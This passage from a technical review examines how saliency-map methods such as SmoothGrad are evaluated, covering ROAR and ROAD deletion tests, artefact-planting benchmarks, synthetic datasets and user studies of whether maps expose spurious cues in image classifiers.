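This is probably because ROAR ranked the pixels by their signed values. The bottom tenth then contains the strongest negative gradients, such as those of a dark ball on a bright background, rather than the weakest gradients. ROAR would remove the ball last, and the new network could still recognise it.

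Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this the "Sign issue" in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. They prove that, under mild conditions, pixels with negative values can become more informative about the class once the positive ones are removed. One remedy is to rank pixels by absolute value. In an example with Integrated Gradients and 90 percent of the pixels removed, this brought the new network's accuracy to 6 percent below the accuracy for random removal.

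Their preferred remedy is to keep the top pixels and remove the rest. To save time, they also retrain only the last layer of the original network instead of the whole network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster. It also leaves the earlier layers the same as in the network the map is supposed to explain.

Hooker and colleagues judged the version of the test that keeps the top pixels a poor way to tell methods apart, because most scores were close together. On Birdsnap and Food-101, however, it reverses the order of the smoothed maps and puts SmoothGrad ahead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. In addition, most published SmoothGrad maps of photographs show absolute values, so a test of the signed ranking is weak evidence about the picture a viewer sees.

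### Retraining changes the question

Hooker and colleagues used 16 artificial inputs to show why retraining is needed. All 16 contained the same disturbance in different strengths plus a little noise, and four also contained the signal for the class. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

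But those 12 inputs are suppressors, so removing them damages the original model. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance by comparing the four remaining inputs with each other. Both test results are therefore correct, because the deletion test measures how much the original model relies on the 12 inputs, while ROAR measures how well a new model can be trained without them.

This difference matters when a map highlights the background. Suppose a network recognises cows only by the grass, and a faithful map highlights the grass. If researchers remove the grass from every picture and retrain, the new network could learn to recognise cows by their horns instead. Its accuracy would hardly fall, so ROAR would give the faithful map a bad score. Srinivas and Fleuret also object that retraining can direct a network to parts of the image that the original ignored.

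Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide each other's importance, as in the rule "Y is true if A or D is true". If A and D usually occur together, removing A barely lowers a retrained model's accuracy, because the model can still predict Y from D. An accurate map of a model that uses only A could then score worse than a random ranking that happens to remove both. They consider this a problem for very simple models that ignore some inputs completely, but not for deep networks. They also suggest testing several removal levels, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last redundant input is removed. Cai and colleagues are less confident, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network uses all the informative features.

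ROAR also produces one accuracy for a whole dataset. If SmoothGrad-Squared maps mark both cows and grass, a large fall in accuracy shows that the marked pixels together were informative, but not whether the grass contributed or whether the original network used it.

### The shape of the holes

Retraining adds another problem, because the new network can learn from the position of the removed pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and ROAR replaces the marked pixels with grey. The new network can then answer by finding the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

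Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a ResNet-18 on black-and-white masks that showed only which pixels ROAR would remove. With masks from smoothed Integrated Gradients maps, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for full images.

They describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after the removal. Then

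$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The test should measure only $I(C;x'\mid M)$, which is what the remaining pixel values add once the mask is known. $I(C;M)$ is what the mask alone reveals. The last term could offset $I(C;M)$, but it is zero when the filled image shows exactly which pixels were removed, as it does with a uniform grey filler.

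Rong and colleagues make the holes hard to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of one sixth, and each diagonal one has a weight of one twelfth. If the direct neighbours have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets about 0.5. For larger holes, the software solves the equations for all missing pixels together.

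With a uniform filler, smoothed Integrated Gradients ranked last of four related methods when the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels first, but first when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first. With the new filler, it ranked first in both orders, ahead of the unsmoothed, squared and variance versions. Across eight methods, the correlation between the rankings from the two orders rose from about 0 to 0.61.

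Retraining also became almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore leave it out and call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. These results are for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, with and without smoothing, so they do not directly contradict the ROAR result for smoothed plain gradients, but they show that the choice of filler can move a smoothed map from last place to first.

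### Blurring a map can raise its score

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are very similar. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours. A network can therefore estimate an isolated missing pixel from those around it, but not the middle of a large hole. This favours maps whose highlights form compact patches.

Song, Cha and Seo (2026; first version 2023) tested this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with two rankings that ignore the network. One removes random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table shows ROAR accuracy on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

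| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

By ROAR's standard the rectangle is an excellent explanation, although it contains no information about any network.

The researchers then blurred real maps before using them to remove pixels. They made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78, though many of the differences were small. Among unblurred maps, a simple measure of the mask's blurriness accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

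The theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality, which implies that a program that sees only the map cannot add information about the network to it. If blurring the map improves its score, the score must therefore depend on something other than information about the network. Suppose an image has two pixels, where the first determines the class and the second is random, and a map marks whichever one the network uses. Replacing every map with a fixed one that always marks the first pixel gives a perfect score, because removing that pixel leaves a retrained network guessing. But the fixed map is the same for every network, so it contains no information about any particular one.

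This result means that a better ROAR or ROAD score is not enough to show that a map is more faithful. It also casts doubt on the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because a method that removes whole objects makes compact holes. Song and colleagues do not work out how much of that lead comes from the shape of the holes. They recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside their scores. The result does not prove that blurred maps are worse. Blurring adds no information, but it might remove specks that obscure a pattern, just as cleaning a noisy recording can make the words easier to understand.

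### Keeping only a few pixels

Researchers can also look for the smallest set of pixels that is enough for a confident answer, instead of removing the important ones. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did this on CIFAR-10 without a gradient map. Their program repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least, until almost no pixels remain.

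On average, fewer than 5 percent of the pixels were enough for 99 percent confidence. The table gives the results for ResNet-18.

| Test images | Original network | New network trained on such images |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 95.2% | – |
| The 5% of pixels found by the search | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| A random 5% of pixels | 10.1% | 51.3% |

Four people who saw the 5 percent images got 19.2 percent of them right, while people classify about 94 percent of the full images correctly.

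For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster search that uses gradients to mask many pixels at a time. On average, Inception v3 needed about 9 percent of an image's pixels to reach 90 percent confidence. Many of these pixels were outside the object. For a pizza, they were on the edge of the plate and the table; for a giant panda, they included bamboo; and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. In a random sample of 1,000 images, the pixels were concentrated along the image borders.

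A background highlight that looks absurd to a person may mark pixels that the network can use to get the right answer. Carter and colleagues warn against explanation methods that favour sensible-looking maps, because a faithful map of such a network should sometimes look like nonsense.

However, the search looks for any set of pixels that is enough to keep the confidence high, and the network may use quite different pixels when it sees the whole pizza. A different search on CIFAR-10 found sets with more pixels near the edges, and for one network a cluster along the bottom border came only from the way the program broke ties. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises a related objection to insertion tests, which is that even if a few pixels are enough for a confident answer, the network may process them through different internal pathways than it uses for the full image.

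The sets also depend on the network. When Carter and colleagues showed one ResNet-18's 5 percent images to another ResNet-18, the second network classified only 25.8 percent correctly. New networks of any tested architecture could learn from such images, which the researchers take as evidence that the patterns are real features of the photographs. But the search favours pixels that support the predicted class, so, as in the experiments with masks, the positions of the surviving pixels may reveal the class even if their colours do not. Rong and colleagues did not test these masks, so it is unclear how much of the 95 percent comes from the masks' shape.

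### Filling the holes with realistic content

Some recent tests inpaint the removed pixels to avoid giving the classifier unfamiliar images. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, in four steps.

1. Find the class with the second-highest score for the image.
2. Divide the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and select the 10 to 50 percent that the map ranks highest.
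3. Let Stable Diffusion repaint these patches, with the name of the second class as the prompt.
4. Check whether the network now chooses that class. If it does, weight the result by how well the new image's map for that class matches the repainted patches and the areas that already supported it.

Requiring the classifier to switch to one particular new label filters out accidental changes. With ordinary fillers, the classifier often labeled a damaged photograph "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain".

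For the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first in three ordinary tests (deletion, blurring and filling with the average colour), but Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranked first in the repainting test. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad had benefited from its scattered highlights, because scattered holes make a picture especially unfamiliar to the network. This explanation fits the random-removal results, and it means that SmoothGrad's success in ordinary deletion tests is weak evidence that it finds the right pixels.

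The new ranking is not neutral either. Stable Diffusion has trouble repainting isolated pixels, so the researchers average over patches, which blurs a SmoothGrad map before the test begins. A method that marks one large area also gives Stable Diffusion more room to draw a convincing new object. The network's output may then change because of the new object, even if it did not depend on the original content of that area. The weights in the last step also come from the explanation method under test.

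Cohen and colleagues report that their test's ranking matches people's preferences better than other tests' rankings do, but people may simply prefer maps that cover the object.

### Large comparisons disagree about smoothing

A method's rank depends heavily on which version of the test researchers choose. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 explanation methods on photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. They used 20 measures, 11 of which were meant to capture faithfulness, for a total of 7,560 combinations. On images, the plain gradient ranked 9th of 17 in the deletion test, 13th with ROAD and 15th in the insertion test. For four of the 17 methods, agreement among the measures was significantly better than that of random rankings in only about 27 percent of cases.

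Klein and colleagues also added smoothing to their five best methods for images. SmoothGrad changed the average faithfulness score by less than 0.01 for four of them, for example from 0.390 to 0.394 for Integrated Gradients, but lowered DeepLIFT's score from 0.422 to 0.345. VarGrad did not consistently improve the scores either. Klein and colleagues conclude, contrary to the ROAR study, that neither kind of smoothing substantially improves faithfulness. The five methods did not include the plain gradient, so this comparison does not settle whether ordinary SmoothGrad maps are more faithful than unsmoothed gradient maps.

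Researchers still disagree about what to do about this. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey called ROAR one of the more defensible tests, despite the computation it requires, because it controls for unfamiliar images. *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, from the same month, describes rankings of explanation methods as untrustworthy because the measures are so unreliable. Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures and reporting the spread of a method's ranks as well as their average, since a middling average can come from a method that is mediocre on every test or from one that ranks at the top on half of them and at the bottom on the rest.

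## Do smoothed maps find a feature the network is known to use?

Deletion tests disagree partly because nobody knows which pixels the network used. Several teams have therefore built networks that use known pixels. They add a mark to some of the training images, arrange the labels so that a network must use the mark to classify accurately, and then check whether the map highlights the mark.

To ensure that a network relies on an added watermark, the experimenter also has to make the plumage useless for identifying the bird species. If every picture of one species has a watermark but the plumage is still informative, the network may use the watermark, the plumage or both, and its accuracy will be high in all three cases.

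### Bird photographs with random labels

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) randomly reassign labels to limit how accurately a network can classify birds by their plumage. In a task with two species, each photograph keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other one. A network that uses only the bird has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 80 percent when $r = 0.8$ and 50 percent, the same as guessing, when $r = 0.5$. The researchers then add an artefact to every photograph in one of the new classes and leave the other class unchanged. A network whose accuracy is far above this limit must be using the artefact.

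They collected 1,200 photographs of each species from Flickr and paired species that networks easily confuse, such as two kinds of tern. There were five artefacts:

- a blur everywhere outside a central circle
- a dimmed centre
- a vertical stripe with shifted colours
- a vertical stripe in which random colours replace some of the pixels
- a watermark with the letters "IMG" and four random digits, placed at random inside a fixed rectangle

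With $r = 0.5$, they trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch, each on a random pair of species and a random artefact. Seventy percent of the networks reached a test accuracy above 95 percent. A network that ignored the artefact would have less than a one in $10^{43}$ chance of getting 190 of the 200 test photographs right.

For these accurate networks, the researchers measured the share of each map that fell in the changed region $F$:

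$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the map's value for pixel $i$. They expected a share close to 100 percent, whatever the size of the region. A random map would get the region's share of the image area.

None of the five methods Zhou and colleagues tested consistently placed close to 100 percent of its total in the changed region. The best was Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP that compares the image with other photographs from the test set. When the changed region covered 40 percent of the image, it contained 69 percent of the SHAP total on average. Pixels inside the region were then about 3.3 times as strong on average as those outside, but almost a third of the total lay on pixels that carried no information about the label. SmoothGrad, with 50 copies and 15 percent noise, did worse than SHAP overall, though Zhou and colleagues plot its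 shares network by network and do not state an average.

As a network learns to use the artefact during training, its accuracy rises, and the artefact's share of the map should rise too. This share rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations. Changing the artefact's visibility had no consistent effect, except that SHAP found large watermarks more easily than small ones. This is a drawback because people most need maps for artefacts they would otherwise overlook.

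In another 120 training runs, the researchers varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1, so that the bird became useful again. The artefact's correct share then depends on how it is defined. They used the Shapley value, which splits the network's accuracy between the artefact and the rest of the image according to how much each adds, alone and together with the other. For a nearly perfect network, this gives the artefact a share of at least $1.5 - r$, which is 100 percent at $r = 0.5$ and 50 percent at $r = 1$. SHAP gave watermarks a smaller share as $r$ rose. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range, but only on photographs with the watermark. No method showed the trend for the other artefacts.

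### What a share below 100 percent can mean

A low share shows that a map is a poor guide to the artefact, but not that it misrepresents the network's sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues argue that other features hardly influence an accurate network, since at most 5 percent of its answers are wrong. But pixels that rarely change the answer can still affect the score, like the grass around the dog in the earlier example.

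Pixels outside the changed region can also help the network detect the artefact. A dark centre may come from dimming or from a dark bird, and comparing it with the rim helps the network tell which. The rim would then be a suppressor, like the background in some of the XAI-TRIS images, and a gradient map that marked it would be correct.

### When the missing mark is the evidence

In these experiments, the network recognises one of the classes by the absence of the artefact. When it chooses that class, a correct explanation should highlight where the artefact would have been. Zhou and colleagues found that maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They suggest that the network checks for the watermark and assigns the other class if it finds none.

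A small example shows what this does to a gradient map. Let $m$ be the output of a watermark detector, which is 1 if the image has a watermark and 0 if not. The score for class A is $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m - 0.5)$ and the score for class B is always 1.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Answer | Map for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 2 | 1 | A | marks the watermark |
| No watermark | 0 | 1 | B | black everywhere |

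Both answers depend entirely on the rectangle where watermarks appear, but the map shows this for only one of them. SmoothGrad does not help, because B's score is constant, so its gradient is zero in every noisy copy. In a real network, the map for B would show only the small gradients that remain elsewhere, and a viewer might mistake these for the reason for the answer.

A correct map can also look wrong when the network relies on the absence of a feature. Suppose photographs in class A have a watermark along the top edge and those in class B have one along the bottom edge. A network can solve this task by checking only the top edge. For a photograph in class B, a correct map would highlight the top edge, which has no watermark. A scorer who counts only highlights on the visible watermark would give this map zero.

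Zhou and colleagues therefore score maps against the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any of the possible changes could have affected. In this example, it includes both edges. This makes the measure less precise, because a map that wrongly marks the bottom edge also gets full credit.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Earlier studies kept the original labels. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs after pasting all the birds onto skies and all the dogs onto bamboo forests. The network then matched 97 percent of empty skies and bamboo forests to the right animal, so it had learned to use the background.

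They compared the maps of 190 such images with two ideal maps. The first was a mask, evenly bright across the background and black on the animal. The second was that mask multiplied by a map of the background without the animal. The table gives the similarity (SSIM) for some of the methods. For random maps, the similarity was almost zero.

| Method | Evenly bright background | Background weighted by its own map |
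|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal a background that a network has wrongly learned to use. Smoothing barely changed the plain gradient's scores. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which they describe as the square of the SmoothGrad map, ranged from worst to best depending on which ideal map they were compared with. This is probably because squaring leaves a few bright pixels on a nearly black map, and SSIM treats two black areas as identical. Such a map therefore scores low against an evenly bright background but high against another nearly black map, so VarGrad's score of 0.98 is weak evidence that it finds the background best.

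*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) offers some independent support for a squared variant. For a photograph of an airplane, Integrated Gradients marked both the airplane and the sky, while a squared and smoothed version marked the sky. The paper also follows the design of Adebayo and colleagues to build a network with a known false clue, and it names the squared version as the most promising method for exposing the clue.

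Zhou and colleagues dispute the ground truth behind such experiments. They trained a network on the images of birds against sky and dogs against bamboo, and found that it could be highly accurate with the background alone, the animal alone or both. The 97 percent result therefore shows that the background was enough, but not that the network ignored the animal. A map that marks both the dog and the bamboo could be entirely correct, yet scoring it against the ideal maps would count the dog as an error.

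They also object that the ideal maps contain a dog-shaped hole, which reveals the animal just as the blacked-out jaguar did. If the dark area in a map exactly matches the dog's outline, the network may have used that outline.

### Pasted dogs with adjustable importance

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared pairs of networks so that they did not need to know the correct map for either one. They pasted objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes, with 1,000 images for every combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The object network reached 91 percent accuracy, which fell to chance when only the scene was left. The scene network reached 94 percent and did slightly better without the objects. A map should therefore mark the object more strongly for the object network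 than for the scene network.

SmoothGrad showed a larger contrast between the two networks than the plain gradient did. Only Grad-CAM and TCAV did better. TCAV measures the influence of a whole concept, such as "dog", and does not draw a map.

In a finer version, the researchers trained ten scene networks and varied how many scene classes always contained a dog. Bamboo forest was always one of these classes. The fewer other classes had a dog, the more useful the dog was for identifying the scene. The table gives the accuracy on bamboo forests for five of these networks.

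| Scene classes with a dog | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboo forest with the dog | 97% | 96% | 96% | 92% | 95% |
| Bamboo forest without the dog | 78% | 81% | 78% | 93% | 93% |

The first three networks relied on the dog and the last two did not. The attribution given to the dog in the Grad-CAM maps followed this pattern closely, but it changed much less in the maps from SmoothGrad and the other methods.

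Zhou and colleagues object here too, since a network could always classify the scene from the scene alone, however informative the dog is. They add that an image with parts removed is unfamiliar to the network, so a fall in accuracy does not prove that the network relied on those parts. But all ten networks were trained on bamboo forests only with a dog, so a forest without one was unfamiliar to all of them, and only those for which the dog was informative lost much accuracy. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain this difference, so the comparison between networks is better supported than the ideal maps for birds and dogs.

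The researchers also counted false alarms within a single network. For the scene network, a pasted object is less useful than the scenery it hides, so the map should be weaker in that area after pasting. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM met this condition most often.

In another test, they added a dog-like patch to a scene and adjusted its pixels until the network's class scores stayed almost the same. The map should then stay almost the same too. With every method except the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, the patch's area became much brighter in over 80 percent of the images. So smoothing made the difference between two networks clearer but produced more false alarms within one network. But the patch may contain some pixels that raise the score and others that lower it by the same amount. A map that highlights those pixels could still accurately show the network's sensitivity.

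### Boxes, letters and baseball stadiums

In photographs, it is hard to verify that a network follows exactly the intended rule. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, used very simple images instead. Each has a black background of 64 by 64 pixels and contains some combination of a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4 pixels, placed at random. A rule such as "positive if there is a large box" determines the label. More complex rules combine several objects, such as "positive if there are two boxes", or make one object matter only if another is present.

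The researchers trained a small convolutional network for each of seven rules and tested it separately on every combination of objects. These images can differ in a single object, so the tests show which objects change the network's answer. The researchers then measured the share of each map's total that fell on the objects that matter, and counted a share above 50 percent as a success.

With the two simplest rules, most methods succeeded on average, but SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation were among the exceptions. With the complex rules, every method did worse, and SmoothGrad's scores remained low. Even with simple rules, part of the highlighting fell on irrelevant objects whenever they were in the image. As a result, the maps for different rules looked much alike, and a viewer could not have worked out the rule from them.

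The 50 percent threshold is demanding for small objects, although Kim and colleagues call it lenient. The large box covers 100 of 4,096 pixels, so it gets half of the total only if its pixels are, on average, about 40 times as strong as those elsewhere. The researchers also scored the maps using only the strongest pixels after blurring, and SmoothGrad was again in the weaker group.

The scoring also fails to account for missing marks. Under one rule, an image with the small box but no large box is negative. The researchers count only the small box as the correct region, although adding a large box would change the answer.

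All methods scored lower when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background. For the worst combination of objects, every method scored far below 50 percent, even with simple rules. The networks were still correct on 93 to 99 percent of the test images. Random noise in the background also lowered the methods' scores, but less than the stadiums did.

These results suggest that tests on clean backgrounds make maps look better than they will be on photographs. But some of the drop may occur because the network really is sensitive to seats and floodlights, since a network can be accurate without filtering them out.

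### Why overlap with the object does not measure reliance

The most common way to score a map on ordinary photographs is to measure how much of it lies on the labelled object. This has the same flaw as judging maps by their visual coherence, because a correct map scores badly if the network uses the background. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that infers a baseball bat from a hitter and a glove. A faithful map would highlight the hitter and glove but not the bat.

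High test accuracy does not prove that the network uses the bat, because the hitter and the glove may be in the test photographs as well.

Artificial images do not remove the problem if people still decide what the right map is. In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan (2020) drew ten classes of simple cells and marked the features that distinguish them. Three of the classes differ only in border colour, so a network has to use it. For others, the marked area depends on human judgment, as the researchers acknowledge, and an accurate network may use only part of it.

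### Four photographs in a grid

Another test uses the same kind of two-by-two grid of photographs as the test of certified maps. The score is the share of a class's map that falls on the photograph of that class, so a random map would get 25 percent. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that this does not guarantee a right answer either, because the network processes the whole grid. In one of their grids, two photographs show dogs of different breeds. The features of one dog also raise the network's score for the other breed, so a map that marks both dogs may be correct.

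In one test, the network processes each of four photographs in a grid separately, so each class score depends on only one of them. Any highlight on the other three must be false. Grad-CAM failed this test. When the grid contained two photographs of the same class, it highlighted both, although only one could affect the score.

Gradient-based methods passed almost perfectly because a pixel that cannot affect the score has a gradient of zero. Its gradient is also zero in every noisy copy of the image, so SmoothGrad passes too. Rao and colleagues call passing the test a necessary but not sufficient condition, because the test does not check which pixels within the right photograph matter.

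On the ordinary grid, where all photographs can affect every score, gradient-based maps of the input pixels did poorly. The researchers compared two remedies for Integrated Gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input. One was SmoothGrad with 15 copies and the best noise level between 1 and 30 percent. The other was to blur the finished map with a 129-pixel window, on grids 448 pixels wide. Blurring put significantly more of the map on the right photograph in three of the four combinations of method and network, but it did not improve the gradient times the input for ResNet-18.

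Blurring helps partly because the measure counts only positive values. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values +3 and −1 in the right photograph, and +2 and −2 in a wrong one. The right photograph then has 3 of the 5 units of positive value, or 60 percent. Averaging each pair makes both values +1 in the right photograph and 0 in the wrong one, so the right photograph's share rises to 100 percent. SmoothGrad averages each pixel's value over noisy copies of the image but doesn't average it with its neighbours, so positive and negative values can remain side by side.

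This cancellation is meaningful for the gradient times the input because, in a network made of linear pieces, these values add up to the class score, apart from constant terms. Their sum over an area is therefore roughly what the area contributes to the score. Whether the cancellation is meaningful for a plain SmoothGrad map, which the comparison did not include, is less clear. Blurring also moved some highlights across the borders between the photographs, which slightly lowered its score in the test with separate connections.

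### Removing parts of synthetic birds

*FunnyBirds* (2023) replaces photographs with 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Researchers can measure how much the network relies on a single part by removing it and recording how far the class score falls. They can then check whether the map ranks the parts in the same order. If removing the beak lowers the score by 4 and removing the tail lowers it by 1, the map should give the beak more weight, even if the tail is larger and more colourful.

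This does not require the network to use any particular part, so it avoids the dispute over birds and dogs. The right answer comes from the network under test. Removing one part at a time can still miss parts that substitute for each other, as with the two patches of grass.

The five parts are all on the bird, so they cannot show whether a highlight behind it is justified. The benchmark separately measures background independence, or how little the network's output depends on the rest of the scene. A map is misleading about reliance if it highlights the background for a network that scores high on this measure, or leaves the background dark for one that scores low. Background swaps provide the same kind of information for natural photographs.

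Researchers still use the benchmark. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) used it to compare their method, ConEx, with five others on a ResNet-50. ConEx builds its maps from recognisable concepts such as "yellow beak". They compared the methods on completeness (whether a map includes all the important parts), correctness (whether it includes only those) and contrastivity (whether it distinguishes between classes).

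| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Best of the five existing methods | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

ConEx had an advantage because Elisha and colleagues gave it the benchmark's five parts as its concepts, while the other methods had to find them. The results do not include SmoothGrad or background independence, so they do not show how well a smoothed map would separate important parts from unimportant ones.

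Zhou and colleagues recommend testing SmoothGrad on your own collection of images before using it, which doesn't require a published benchmark. A hospital worried about timestamps on its X-rays, for example, could shuffle the labels, add a timestamp to the images in one of the new classes and train a network on the result. If the smoothed maps of this network do not highlight the timestamp, then a lack of highlighted timestamps in the real network's maps is only weak evidence that the real network ignores them.

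## Do people draw wrong conclusions from these maps?

A viewer can misread a map in two ways. They may conclude that the network relies on the background when it does not, as someone might after seeing the highlights around the book in Molnar's greyhound photograph. Or they may trust a network because its map highlights the object, even though the network depends on the background. Planted artefacts can test the maps themselves, but only experiments with viewers can show how often people make these errors. Several teams have run such experiments, and they have measured the first error much better than the second.

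### Captions on pictures of cabs

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption at the bottom. The caption always named the object for one network, while random words replaced some or all of the correct captions for the other three.

The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it used the picture or the caption. All four still recognised cabs well, so the researchers concluded that the picture mattered more than the caption for this class. For cucumbers, the answer depended on how many of the training captions had been wrong.

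Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then tried to tell this from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps. Each worker judged one network, either the one with only correct captions or the one with only random words. For each class and map type, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on a 10-point scale and their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

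Workers correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. They were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. They thought the caption mattered more for the cab network with correct captions, but saw no clear difference for the one with random words. Whenever one of the two map types led to the right answer, the other did not, so a viewer's conclusion could have depended on which type they saw.

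The right answer is less certain for the network with correct captions, because it may have used both cues, as in the experiment with birds on sky and dogs on bamboo. It is clearer in the case with random words, because the network had no reason to rely on words that give no information about the class.

The workers may still have read the brightness of those maps correctly. Letters have sharp edges, and a network can stay sensitive to features that don't help it classify images, like the patch of random pixels on the CIFAR-10 images. In that case, the workers' mistake was to assume that the network relied on the letters because it was sensitive to them.

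### Backgrounds that viewers did not suspect

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The classifiers were ResNet-50 networks that identified ten dog breeds. One was sound, and another had learned from images in which each breed was pasted onto its own kind of background, such as a canyon or a wheat field. Participants saw photographs, the network's predictions and one type of map, then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

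With SmoothGrad or plain gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for the sound network and 2 for the flawed one. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said the flawed network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. But the ratings for this network varied widely, and some participants still recommended it. The study doesn't report ratings from people who saw no maps, so it is unclear how much the maps affected the ratings.

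Two years later, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a control group, which saw only the classifier's predictions. The other participants also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for whole concepts, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and again asked whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned only half of the participants that the network might rely on misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

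| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the flawed network, and it did so only with a warning. The researchers conclude that the explanations they tested are ineffective for finding a cue the user does not already suspect.

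The SmoothGrad maps did make people without a warning slightly more doubtful of the flawed network. Their median rating was 3 if they saw the maps and 4 if they saw only predictions, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a company that relied on these testers could easily have sold the network.

Measurements from the same study help explain why viewers struggled. The researchers trained networks with three kinds of planted cue, including a small text tag and a blur over the whole background. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 percent of the time. They then compared SmoothGrad maps with an ideal map that marked only the cue. The table gives the similarity (SSIM).

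| Images | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, sound network | Background blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

For dogs and knees, the maps matched the ideal map almost as well when the network did not rely on the tag as when it did. A viewer who sees a highlighted tag therefore learns little about whether the network relies on it. Shared dark areas raise SSIM, so they may make the two columns look more alike than the highlights are. For the blur, the maps hardly resembled the ideal map even though the network relied on the blur. A viewer can also easily overlook a blurred background.

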